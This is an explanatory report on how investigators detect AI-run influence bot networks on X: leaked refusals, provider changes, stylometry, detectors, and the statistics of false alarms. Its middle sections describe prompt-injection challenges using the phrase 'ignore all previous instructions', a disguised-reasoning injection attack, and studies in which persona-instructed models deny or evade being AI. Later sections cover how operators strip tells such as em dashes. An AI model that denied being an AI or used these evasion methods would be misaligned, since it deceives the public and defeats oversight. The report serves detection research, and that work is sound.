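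The later traces are a better guide to how long leaks in general last. CopyCop was still publishing the model's comments in June 2025, fifteen months after Recorded Future discovered the network and at least seven months after it moved to its own servers. The particular wording changed within months, but the network kept publishing unchecked text.

These cases probably exaggerate how long leaks last. According to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024), researchers mostly discover such networks through tips from outsiders or chance encounters with bots, so an operator who fixed every leak in the first week would be much less likely to appear in the table. But some observations end early because a platform removes the accounts, and nobody can know how long those leaks would have lasted.

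The operators were probably slow to respond because leaks did them very little harm. Technical difficulty can't be the reason, because a program that holds back any post containing a suspicious phrase takes an afternoon to write. After the post of 7 May, the American botnet kept adding accounts and increased its output. As of their report on 30 September, Linvill and Warren had found no sign that X had suspended any of the botnet's accounts. CyberCX likewise saw X take only sporadic action against Green Cicada, even against accounts with obvious links to one another.

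X moved much faster against the related network in 2026. It suspended the accounts a day after Crikey's first article, according to ASPI's *X's pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026). By then the operators had been using some of the stolen accounts for about eight months. If operators expected each leak to lead to a suspension, they would have more reason to filter their output, and investigators would have fewer leaks to find.

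Operators have also changed how their accounts behave. The contractor Two Six Technologies studied pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X that hid their affiliation and were either automated or misrepresented who they were. Cyber Security News reports that, in data from 2024 to 2026, both groups halved their posting volume, used more images and imitated human sleeping hours. Posting less should mean fewer leaks. Two Six Technologies identified the accounts with its own machine-learning method, which would miss accounts that had adapted well enough to escape it.

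### Providers remove traces too

A trace can also disappear without any effort by the operator, because the model's developer has changed the wording of its replies. In 2023 ChatGPT's replies included "as an AI language model" so often that a search for the phrase exposed fox8. The phrase still appeared in 2024, in the American botnet's post of 7 May and in Green Cicada's posts. It appears in none of the leaks that Recorded Future and Crikey quote from 2025 and 2026. The closest match is a CopyCop passage with a sentence that begins "As an AI chatbot". A handful of leaks from different models cannot establish a trend, but they fit the wider decline of the phrase as chatbot makers trained their models to answer more directly.

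OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025, which replaces some refusals with milder posts and makes the wording of the remaining refusals less uniform. A published refusal that gives its reasons would probably reveal more about the request than the old apology did, but investigators would have to find it by chance or by searching accounts they already suspected.

A provider's change reaches every operator who uses the new model at once, whereas each operator has to write a separate filter. But software that calls an older version of a model keeps that version's behaviour until the provider retires it, and an open-weight model keeps its behaviour for as long as anyone runs it. An outdated phrase can therefore help date the model behind a post, just as the cutoff date helped Recorded Future narrow down the model CopyCop used.

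These changes affect companies' own records less. An output filter hides a refusal from the public, but the provider would still have a record of, for example, ChatGPT's refusal to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Similarly, an operator who tells a model to avoid em dashes removes them from the posts, but the instruction stays in the provider's logs. Operators can keep such evidence from the provider only by switching to a model it doesn't serve.

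### What it costs to switch

That move used to mean a large loss of quality. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the number of days between an open-weight model's score on an index of many ability tests and the first date a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

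The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its files became public on 4 November. The other major releases Raschka lists since 2024 were 71 to 175 days behind at launch, with no steady trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

A gap of three or four months matters little for writing short political replies. The American botnet made do with an uncensored model in mid-2024. If Recorded Future identified the right model, CopyCop was still using a version of Llama 3 in 2025, more than a year after Meta released it. Capability matters more to an operator who wants a model to write complex software or manage many accounts without supervision.

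Hardware is a bigger obstacle for anyone who wants the best open-weight models. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the size of each. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, needs about 4 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can handle. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and would need about 550 gigabytes at the same compression, which means renting or buying a server with several specialised chips. A state agency can easily pay for that, but a lone operator with the kind of equipment CyberCX had in mind would have to use a smaller model.

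An open-weight model may also refuse unsafe requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 online repositories of open-weight models whose safeguards someone had altered, and tested 20 of the models on unsafe requests, including requests for election disinformation. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, and modified ones complied far more often. An operator who downloads a popular model therefore avoids the provider's logs but may still publish refusals. To avoid refusals as well, the operator has to find a modified version or make one, and modifying the largest models takes expertise and a lot of computing power.

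The 19.2% figure overstates the difficulty for most influence operations, because the researchers deliberately wrote unsafe prompts. Any version of the model is unlikely to refuse to write a partisan reply about immigration or a cheerful post about a hockey game. For that kind of work, switching to an open-weight model was already easy in 2024, but operators who switched still needed software to distinguish finished posts from the model's comments about them.

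## Challenging a suspected bot to reveal itself

Researchers studied fox8 and CopyCop using text that the operators' software had published by accident. Outsiders can also try to provoke such a leak. The best-known method is to reply to a suspected bot with "ignore all previous instructions" and then ask for something absurd, such as a poem. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, traces the practice on Twitter to September 2022, when users tried it on a bot called @remoteli_io. It became more popular in 2023 and 2024.

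### Why a stranger's reply could work

To converse with people, a bot's software has to send their messages to the model along with the operator's instructions (for example, to play a disappointed voter and answer the post below). The model receives both as one stream of text. Markers can show where one message ends and the next begins, but Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a paper from OpenAI, that models often gave a developer's instructions and an outsider's text the same priority. They compare this to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. A stranger could therefore override the operator's instructions by writing new ones, a technique called prompt injection.

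A challenge on a social network works only if the software running the account reads replies and sends them to the model, the model follows the challenger's instruction, and the software posts the result unchecked. If any step fails, the challenger gets either no reply or an ordinary one. The Digital Yard Signs accounts, for instance, responded to posts but never to replies, so a challenger could have reached their model only by putting the challenge in an original post.

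### Cases from 2024

DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) reports that the X user Toby Muresianu got an account to write a poem. The account had posed as a disgruntled Democrat who wouldn't vote. In August 2024 D'Souza published examples of similar challenges to accounts that seemed to belong to Green Cicada, the network linked to China. In some of these challenges, users asked the accounts to "react" or wrote "I leave it to your discretion", without telling the model to ignore anything, and got a stock reply in which the account identified itself as an AI.

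Such phrases may have worked because they gave the model nothing to write about, so it fell back on its usual self-introduction. The American botnet's May 2024 leak probably had a similar cause. If so, training a model to put the operator's instructions first would not reliably prevent these replies, because the stranger's message doesn't conflict with those instructions.

The evidence from these exchanges is weaker than it looks, because a person who recognises the joke may write the poem for fun, and anyone can fake a screenshot. The original posts also disappear. In May 2024, Know Your Meme's *Why Are Twitter / X Users Trying To Bait Bots* examined an exchange that was missing the bot's side, perhaps because X had suspended the account. The article concluded that the trick no longer seemed to work.

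The account hisvault.eth shows how hard it can be to tell a bot from a prank. In June 2024 it posted what looked like an error message about expired ChatGPT credits, which listed its origin as "RU" and included a prompt to argue in English for the Trump administration. According to the Daily Dot, the account replied when a user joked that Russia's security service had forgotten to pay its bill. An operator's faulty software could have published the error message, or a prankster could have typed it, and the reply doesn't settle which because a prankster would have answered too.

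### Training models to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues proposed fixing the underlying weakness by ranking the sources of instructions. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's messages, then text from third parties such as web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with the higher ones. For example, a chatbot selling cars should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it shouldn't sell a car for a dollar even if the customer tells it to ignore its instructions.

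"The Instruction Hierarchy" fine-tunes GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, it splits a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, places the parts at different ranks, and trains the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, it trains the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. Defence against attempts to extract the developer's prompt improved by 63%, but the training also made the model sometimes refuse harmless requests.

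TechRadar's *ChatGPT won't let you give it instruction amnesia anymore* reported that OpenAI began using the method in a public model in July 2024, with GPT-4o mini. Willison's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* relayed an early finding by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that the protection had little effect on common injection techniques.

OpenAI has since included the ranking in its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The Spec cites "IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS" as text that should not change how a model interprets higher-ranking instructions. In one example, a student tells an AI tutor to ignore its instructions and solve a problem, and the tutor keeps giving hints. A bot that behaved this way would answer a challenge in character. In the Spec's version of the car example, however, the correct reply is "Sorry,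 I can't do that." A bot that posted this would still look suspicious, but far less so than one that posted a poem.

Newer training has made models more resistant to users who try to override a developer's instructions. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (March 2026) described reinforcement learning on simple conflicts that a short program can grade, such as when a developer tells the model to answer only yes or no and a user tries to get some other kind of answer. A small GPT-5 model's score on an internal test of conflicts between developer and user rose from 0.83 to 0.95.

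Other models are less consistent. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models conflicting developer and user instructions about formatting, wording and style. Some models favoured the developer, some favoured the user, and others showed no preference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. In a further experiment on four of these conflicts, it followed the developer only 13% of the time until the researchers altered its internal activity. This model is closely related to the small Llama models that Recorded Future suspects CopyCop of using. Operators who run such models to stay out of a provider's logs may therefore be more vulnerable to a stranger's challenge, provided their software reads replies.

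Even a well-trained model depends on how the operator's software labels the text. Under the Model Spec, quoted text and web search results carry no authority by default, but unquoted text has the authority of the message that contains it. An operator who pastes a stranger's reply straight into the instructions therefore gives it the operator's authority. More autonomous bots instead fetch posts with a tool. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a review of the year's tests, reports that *IH-Benchmark* (2026) covered 37 model variants and found that a model's resistance to users does not predict its resistance to instructions in tool results. The review also describes an attack that disguises the intruder's text as the model's own reasoning, which succeeded 60% of the time against leading models.

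The famous phrase is therefore unlikely to work in 2026 on a recent commercial model that an operator has set up properly. A more elaborate prompt injection might work, but few people who argue with strangers on X would know how to write one.

### Asking "are you an AI?"

A simpler challenge is to ask the account whether it is an AI. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) forbids Claude to deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes its rule that Claude must "never deny being an AI" to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI persona. The Model Spec's sample answer to "Are you conscious?" identifies the speaker as a large language model, but this example illustrates a default and does not settle what a model should say when a developer has told it to pose as a person.

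Rules of this kind work better for chatbots than for botnets, because the person asking on X is usually not the model's user. The user is the operator's software, which may present the question as material for a writing task, such as drafting a reply in the voice of a Texan mother of three. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that a model serving another company's software "has no way of knowing" whether a separate end user exists.

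Simply telling a model to play a human often stops it from admitting that it is AI. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six text models whether they were AI, using 20 wordings of the question and a range of instructions. As plain assistants, most of the models admitted it almost every time. Telling them to be, say, a 20-year-old woman called Jane cut the rate to below 50% in most models. When the instructions also forbade any mention of AI, every model's rate fell below 1.5%. Even with an added rule to always disclose when asked, the rate stayed under 25%.

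*RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, used questions written or spoken by about 750 people in 49 countries. The table gives its estimates for some of the 17 text models, which were given a role to play but no instruction about disclosure.

| Model | Admitted to being AI when asked directly |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15% |
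| GPT-4o | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 8% |

In scenarios set on social media, models disclosed that they were AI 28% of the time on average. When the researchers told six of the most forthcoming text and speech models never to say they were AI, the models' disclosure rates fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell below 5%, but it didn't necessarily break Anthropic's rule against denying that it is an AI, because the researchers counted evasive answers as failures to disclose.

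In the text tests, the wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation and the choice of model for 18%, so asking in several different ways is more likely to expose a bot than repeating the same question. But people asked directly whether the other party was an AI or a human in only 31% of the questions they came up with, and they used tricks such as telling the model to ignore its instructions in 3.2%.

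*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) suggests that operators who use open-weight models do not need to forbid them from admitting they are AI. Diep asked sixteen such models how they had acquired their expertise, a question that invites the admission without demanding it. The models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of answers when they had no persona, but in only 36.2% when they had a professional one. Adding one sentence that permitted honesty about their true nature raised the rate for a neurosurgeon persona from 22.7% to 66.6%. The models could evidently answer honestly, but the operator decides whether to include that sentence.

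### A test string that stopped Claude

For a time, outsiders could also try to silence a bot that ran on Claude. Anthropic had published a fixed string of characters that made the model stop responding, so that developers could test how their software handled a refusal. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that the string worked anywhere in the text sent to the model. If the software kept it in the conversation history, every later request failed too.

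The string attracted wide notice in January 2026. The blogger Aphyr added it to every page of his site to deter spam written by language models, and found that Claude stopped when asked about those pages. In his tests, the string worked only when the page marked it as code. Readers predicted that software would strip it out, and some agent software did begin to filter it. Anthropic had disabled the effect by May.

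Frichette points out that the string could reveal which company's model a service used. It would have been an awkward test of a social media account, because the refusal came without any message to publish, so the only visible result was silence. An investigator would have had to send many replies, some with the string and some without, and compare how often the account answered. An account would have passed the test if its operator filtered out the string or used another company's model.

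### Identifying a model by its refusals

A challenger who provokes a refusal may learn from its wording which family of models wrote it. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) compared how three open-weight models answered 2,000 harmful prompts. Llama tended to open with "I can't", Qwen with "I'm sorry", and Mistral with phrases such as "It's important to note". *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical, while newer models gave reasons and varied their wording. Wording is therefore a clearer clue for older models. It is also easy to attribute a refusal to the wrong model, because an operator can instruct one model to write like another.

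A more reliable method examines the model's internal activity. When a model refuses a request, this activity shifts in a characteristic direction, which researchers can record as a long list of numbers. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the direction differs between independent model families but stays stable when someone modifies a model. To extract it, an investigator must run prompts through the model's files, but a botnet exposes only short public posts, written under unknown instructions and perhaps edited afterwards. The method would become useful if police seized an operator's server, because investigators could then identify which original model the operator had adapted.

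### How much a provoked reply proves

An admission is much stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose that 28% of bots admit to being AI when asked, the social-media average in *RealityTest*, and that 2% of human users claim to be AI as a joke (an invented figure). An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 28/2, or 14, which would raise the probability that an account is a bot from 50% to about 93%. A failure to admit it has a ratio of 72/98, which would lower the probability from 50% to only 42%. If the operator has forbidden the admission and the rate drops to 3%, an admission has a ratio of just 1.5, and a denial provides almost no evidence.

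A long, fluent poem posted within seconds of the request is better evidence than an admission of being a bot, because few people could write one that fast. It still shows only that a model wrote that reply. A person running the account may have pasted the challenge into a chatbot to amuse the audience.

Exposing one account as a bot provides little evidence about the accounts around it, even if they give the same stock self-introduction. If two accounts revealed the same unusual instructions, that would link them much more closely. Wallace and colleagues describe requests that once got models to repeat their instructions, but they trained their model to refuse such requests. A model can also invent instructions it never received.

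DW reports that in the autumn of 2024 the open-source researcher Elise Thomas spotted a group of pro-Trump accounts on X by their general look, then confirmed her suspicion by searching their existing posts for refusals and confessions. She identified several dozen accounts this way without having to challenge them, which might have alerted the operator. Some of the accounts named OpenAI as the maker of their model, but Thomas could not tell whether a group or a single person ran them. She passed the accounts to OpenAI to investigate further.

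## Writing style as evidence of a machine author

Elise Thomas could confirm her suspicions about the pro-Trump accounts because some of them had posted AI refusal messages and text that identified itself as AI-generated. Most machine-written posts contain nothing so explicit, so investigators have to rely on writing style.

### Where a model's style comes from

Some of a model's writing habits plausibly come from safety training. A model trained to avoid harmful or misleading answers tends to hedge, add disclaimers and give both sides of a political dispute, which would look odd from a supposed partisan. Favourite words, tidy lists and em dashes more likely come from general tuning, because the people who rate replies tend to prefer clear, organised prose. This division is partly guesswork, since experiments usually compare a model before and after all its tuning and so can't isolate the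 effect of safety training.

The em dash is the most famous of these habits. Freeburg (2026) argues in *The Last Fingerprint* that models pick it up from web text in markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists, and that tuning then strengthens or removes it. Freeburg asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, GPT-5.4 used 1.4, and two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1.

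Freeburg also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning. The untuned version produced four em dashes in 8,186 words and the tuned version produced none in 9,241, so in this case tuning removed them. Outsiders cannot check whether tuning made em dashes more frequent in ChatGPT or Claude, because the untuned versions are not public.

Em dashes would therefore be a poor way to find an operator who uses Llama, as CopyCop probably did. They are weak evidence even for a model that uses them often. At Freeburg's rates, and if dashes are randomly distributed, a 40-word post by GPT-4.1 has about a 35% chance of containing one, against 12% for a post by the average essayist, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3. For GPT-5.4 the chance is under 6%, so a dash would be slight evidence of a human author. Ordinary social media users probably type fewer em dashes than essayists do, because standard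 keyboards have no key for them, and this would raise both ratios.

### Counting words in large collections

Favourite words are easier to measure across many texts than in one. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, examined 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word they extended the trend of 2021 and 2022 to predict q, the share of 2024 abstracts that would contain it. They then compared q with the actual share, p, in two ways:

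gap = p − q

ratio = p / q

"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted. "Potential" is a much more common word, and the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted. In total, 379 style words, mostly verbs, were unusually frequent. During the Covid pandemic, by contrast, almost all the words that surged described subject matter, such as "remdesivir". Kobak and colleagues combined marker words to estimate that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts had been processed with a language model.

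Kobak and colleagues warn that their method cannot identify individual machine-edited texts. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many biomedical abstracts as predicted. If human authors still used the word at the predicted rate, 27 of every 28 abstracts containing it, or 96%, would have it because of a model, and the word would be strong evidence about a single abstract. The calculation applies only to biomedical abstracts from 2024, few of which contain the word, and it fails if people have started using the word themselves.

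The gap also understates how many authors use AI, because some texts would have contained the word anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for this. Let β be the share of texts written with AI help, and m the share of those texts that contain the word. Then

p = (1 − β)q + βm

and, since m cannot exceed 1,

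β ≥ (p − q) / (1 − q)

In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained "these", against a predicted 33%. Dividing the 17-point gap by the 67% of abstracts predicted not to contain the word gives a corrected minimum of 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues then searched for the set of marker words that gave the highest reliable minimum. They estimate that 89% of full papers showed signs of AI help by December 2025, though many of these may have had only light editing.

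An investigator could in principle use the same method on thousands of replies to a politician and estimate how many involved AI. The investigator would need a large collection of comparable posts from before ChatGPT, and the estimate would not show which accounts to investigate.

### Telling one model from another

A trained classifier can combine thousands of small differences that a person would be unlikely to notice. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same requests to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each model and tested it on 1,000 more. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

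To find out where the differences lay, they altered the replies and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| Text given to the classifier | Correct model named |
|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1% |
| Chinese translations | 91.8% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

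Word choice alone identifies the model most of the time, since the classifier did well without word order or punctuation. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", and Claude "according to" and "based on". The results for translations and summaries suggest that the models also differ in what they include. However, each new classifier was trained on text altered in the same way as the text it was tested on. An investigator who doesn't know that an operator has paraphrased or translated the posts would probably do worse.

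The classifier also has to choose from a fixed list of models. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data and then tested the classifier on Grok's replies, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. An investigator whose list lacks the operator's model could therefore get a confident wrong answer. Models can also acquire another model's style through training. After the researchers trained two different models on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier's accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

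Accuracy levelled off at around 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words, which is several times the length of a typical post on X. The study also compared models only with each other, but an investigator usually has to ask first whether a model wrote the text at all.

### Detectors on short posts

In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) compared 11,000 human tweets on subjects such as abortion and Brexit with posts by AI models on the same subjects. They measured each difference on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means every AI post had more of a feature than every human post. GPT-4o's posts scored 0.92 for emojis, 0.60 for length and 0.39 for contractions, but −0.47 for mentions of other users. Under ideal conditions, a detector could recognise posts by unmodified models with up to 99% accuracy.

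Most of these differences almost vanished when the researchers adapted the models to social media style. The score for emojis fell to 0.05 and the score for contractions to −0.02. Detectors did much worse on these posts, particularly without access to the adapted model, and human readers judged only 54% of posts correctly. The 99% figure therefore applies when the operator has made no effort to fit in and the investigator has many examples of the same model's writing.

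Commercial detectors have improved much since 2023. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) summarises a test by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago in which the commercial detector Pangram made almost no errors, while an open-source tool flagged up to 78% of human text as machine-written. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* reports that Pangram's error rates mostly stayed below 1% on short texts, but that two other commercial detectors struggled with very short samples.

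Short texts remain a problem for detectors. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) notes that Pangram works best on full sentences and more than 100 words, but a standard post on X has room for only about 50. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used Fast-DetectGPT, an open-source detector, only on texts of at least 200 characters. Only 42% of the 2024–25 posts it sampled from its comparison communities were long enough, and the detector did not reliably catch machine-written comments.

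Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, built detectors for social media. They had two open-weight models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in real discussions, producing 263,594 pairs of human and machine messages in 17 languages. They report results as AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random machine post higher than a random human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Their best detector reached 0.92 on messages under 50 characters and 0.99 on those over 150.

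On single posts from the fox8 dataset, which the detectors had never seen, the AUCs of the three best detectors fell to between 0.71 and 0.72. A fourth, which relied on hand-chosen linguistic features, scored 0.60, and Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Fox8 should have been an easy test, because its operator used an early ChatGPT and the accounts had already revealed that they were automated. The drop suggests that a detector's score on data like its training data is a poor predictor of its performance on a real botnet.

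### False alarms

How often a detector flags human writers matters as much as how many machine-written posts it catches. Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. All three caught nearly all plain AI text but missed much more when a model imitated a particular author.

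Even if the 495 passages were independent, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6% with no false alarms observed. The passages came from only 99 authors, so they are not fully independent. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) likewise found no false alarms by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, but only 50 were Reddit posts, so the rate for Reddit posts could still be as high as about 6%.

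Error rates also depend on what counts as a positive result. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI and accepting lower confidence raised the false-positive rate about tenfold. Investigators of influence operations have a reason to count mixed verdicts, because operators often edit a model's drafts, but doing so would produce more false positives.

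Detectors wrongly flag some writers more often than others. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which describes the experiment, attributes the bias to predictable wording. Many detectors treat predictable text as machine-written, and people with a smaller English vocabulary tend to write more predictably.

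Newer tests show that the rate of false alarms depends heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Binoculars flagged almost none of them as machine-written, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, a detector based on the RoBERTa language model flagged 93%, and a simple statistical test flagged all of them. After native speakers edited the manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT's false alarms rose to 32%, while MAGE's fell from 17% to 8%. The author and content stayed the same, so the detectors were responding to style.

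Half of the documents in that study had at least 950 words, so the rates don't apply directly to social media. The bias may be worse in short posts. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum. Almost every post on X is that short. An investigator looking for foreigners who pose as Americans should therefore expect to flag some honest immigrants.

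### How often a flag is right

Suppose 1% of the accounts on a platform are machine-run, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of human accounts. Among 10,000 accounts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-run ones and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so about 49% of the flagged accounts would be machine-run.

Catching more machine-run accounts would hardly make the detector's flags more reliable. Even if it caught all 100, only 50% of the accounts it flagged would be machine-run. The false-positive rate and the base rate matter far more, as the table shows for a detector that catches 95% of machine-run accounts.

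| Share of accounts that are machine-run | Flags that are right, with 1% false positives | Flags that are right, with 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 49% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% |

A test on a few hundred human texts cannot distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%, yet the higher rate would wrongly flag five times as many people, a large difference on a big platform. An easier way to make flags more reliable is to raise the base rate by testing only accounts that already look suspicious, such as those that share obscure links. If one in ten of those accounts is machine-run, 91% of the accounts the same detector flags will be machine-run, even with a 1% false-positive rate. But if the suspicious accounts belong mostly to non-native speakers, the false-positive rate may rise too.

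### Pooling an account's posts

An account usually has many posts, and averaging their scores reduces random error. A weak detector might flag 70% of machine-written posts and 10% of human ones. Suppose an investigator checks 20 posts per account and treats the account as machine-run if the detector flags at least half. If the errors are independent, this catches 98% of machine-run accounts and wrongly flags about one person in 140,000.

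A detector's errors on one person's posts are correlated, because people write in consistent ways. In the extreme case, the detector might flag 10% of human posts because one person in ten writes in a style that always triggers it. The investigator would then wrongly flag 10% of people, whether they checked 20 posts from each person or 2,000.

Actual detectors fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors on two posts by the same account, n posts are worth about

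n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent posts. As n grows, this value approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

Trokhymovych and colleagues' results on fox8 give a rough estimate of the correlation ρ. One of their detectors had an AUC of 0.72 on single posts, about 0.97 with 20 posts per account, and 0.989 with all available posts. If the scores were bell-shaped and the errors independent, 20 posts should have given about 0.995. About ten independent posts would give the actual 0.97, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.05. At that correlation, 150 posts are worth about 18 independent ones, and no number of posts is worth more than 20 independent ones.

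Even with an AUC of 0.989, most flags could be wrong on a platform where 1% of accounts are machine-run. Under the same bell-shaped assumption, a threshold that catches 95% of the machine-run accounts would also flag about 5.5% of the human ones, so only about 15% of flags would be right. The comparison may also have been too easy, because the human accounts in the fox8 dataset posted years before ChatGPT and most of the bots promoted cryptocurrency. Averaging amplifies any consistent difference between the two groups, including differences in subject or period unrelated to AI.

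Averaging across an account's posts can also hide a machine author. The hijacked Australian accounts in the network linked to China had years of posts by their real owners, and averaging those with the newer posts would have made the accounts look more human. An investigator who suspects a takeover should compare the posts from before and after it.

Like extra posts, a second detector adds less than one might hope, and for much the same reason. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that AI-written pages that Pangram recognised easily were usually easy for Binoculars too, so the pages that one detector misses are the ones the other is most likely to miss.

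### Habits that fade

Once people know about a stylistic habit, operators can try to remove it. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a network of investment scammers, probably in Cambodia, had told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes. The same report described an influence operation from China whose posts still contained them. The operation attacked the Philippine president and Hong Kong activists, and OpenAI named it "Nine—emdash Line", a pun on the nine-dash line, the boundary China claims in the South China Sea. Anthropic's cases show that by 2026 some political operators were also asking for text without signs of automation.

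The scammers' instruction may not have worked well. ChatGPT used to keep producing em dashes even when users told it to stop, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. In mid-November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it would now follow such a request in a user's custom instructions, as Storyboard18's *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025) reported. In Freeburg's tests in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 produced no em dashes when told not to use them, but GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 used 1.6.

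The default style has changed too. GPT-5.4 used only about a seventh as many em dashes as GPT-4.1 without any instruction to avoid them.

Em dashes have also become more common in writing with no covert purpose. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026) counted em dashes without spaces around them in 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. Their frequency barely changed from 2021 to 2024, then roughly doubled in 2025. The share of releases with at least one rose from about 13% to 25%. Offices that published in every year also showed the increase, so new members alone cannot explain it. But the 2024 election may have brought new staff into existing offices, and the study failed one of the data-quality checks that Czuma set in advance. The results are suggestive evidence that congressional staff were using AI, but they cannot show which releases involved it.

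Some of the change may come from people who have picked up AI's style without using AI. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that people have begun to copy AI vocabulary in speech and that writers deliberately avoid words they associate with AI. They do not know which effect is stronger, though they expect both to be smaller and slower than that of direct editing by AI. Copying makes a marker word weaker evidence of AI use, because more people use the word without AI. Avoidance makes the word rarer in human prose, but careful users also delete it from AI drafts, so a text without it may still have come from a model.

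### Honest users of the same models

A correct detection shows at most that a model helped to write the text, which is also true of text from many honest users. Non-native speakers are especially likely to seek help with English. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025, 72% of biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers showed signs of AI help, compared with 37% from mainly English-speaking countries. Non-native writers may therefore attract suspicion when a detector correctly identifies AI help, as well as when it mistakes their own prose for a model's.

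If honest people also use AI to write, most of the accounts a detector flags can be theirs. In the earlier example, the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of human accounts. Suppose that 10% of human accounts (an invented figure) post text that AI has written or polished, and that the detector flags 95% of these and 1% of the other human accounts. It would then flag about 1,030 of the 9,900 human accounts along with the 95 machine-run ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be machine-run. A perfect detector of AI text would raise that to only 9%, because it would also flag every honest person who posts AI text. Pooling more posts wouldn't help either, since someone who has ChatGPT polish every post will look more like a machine with each one.

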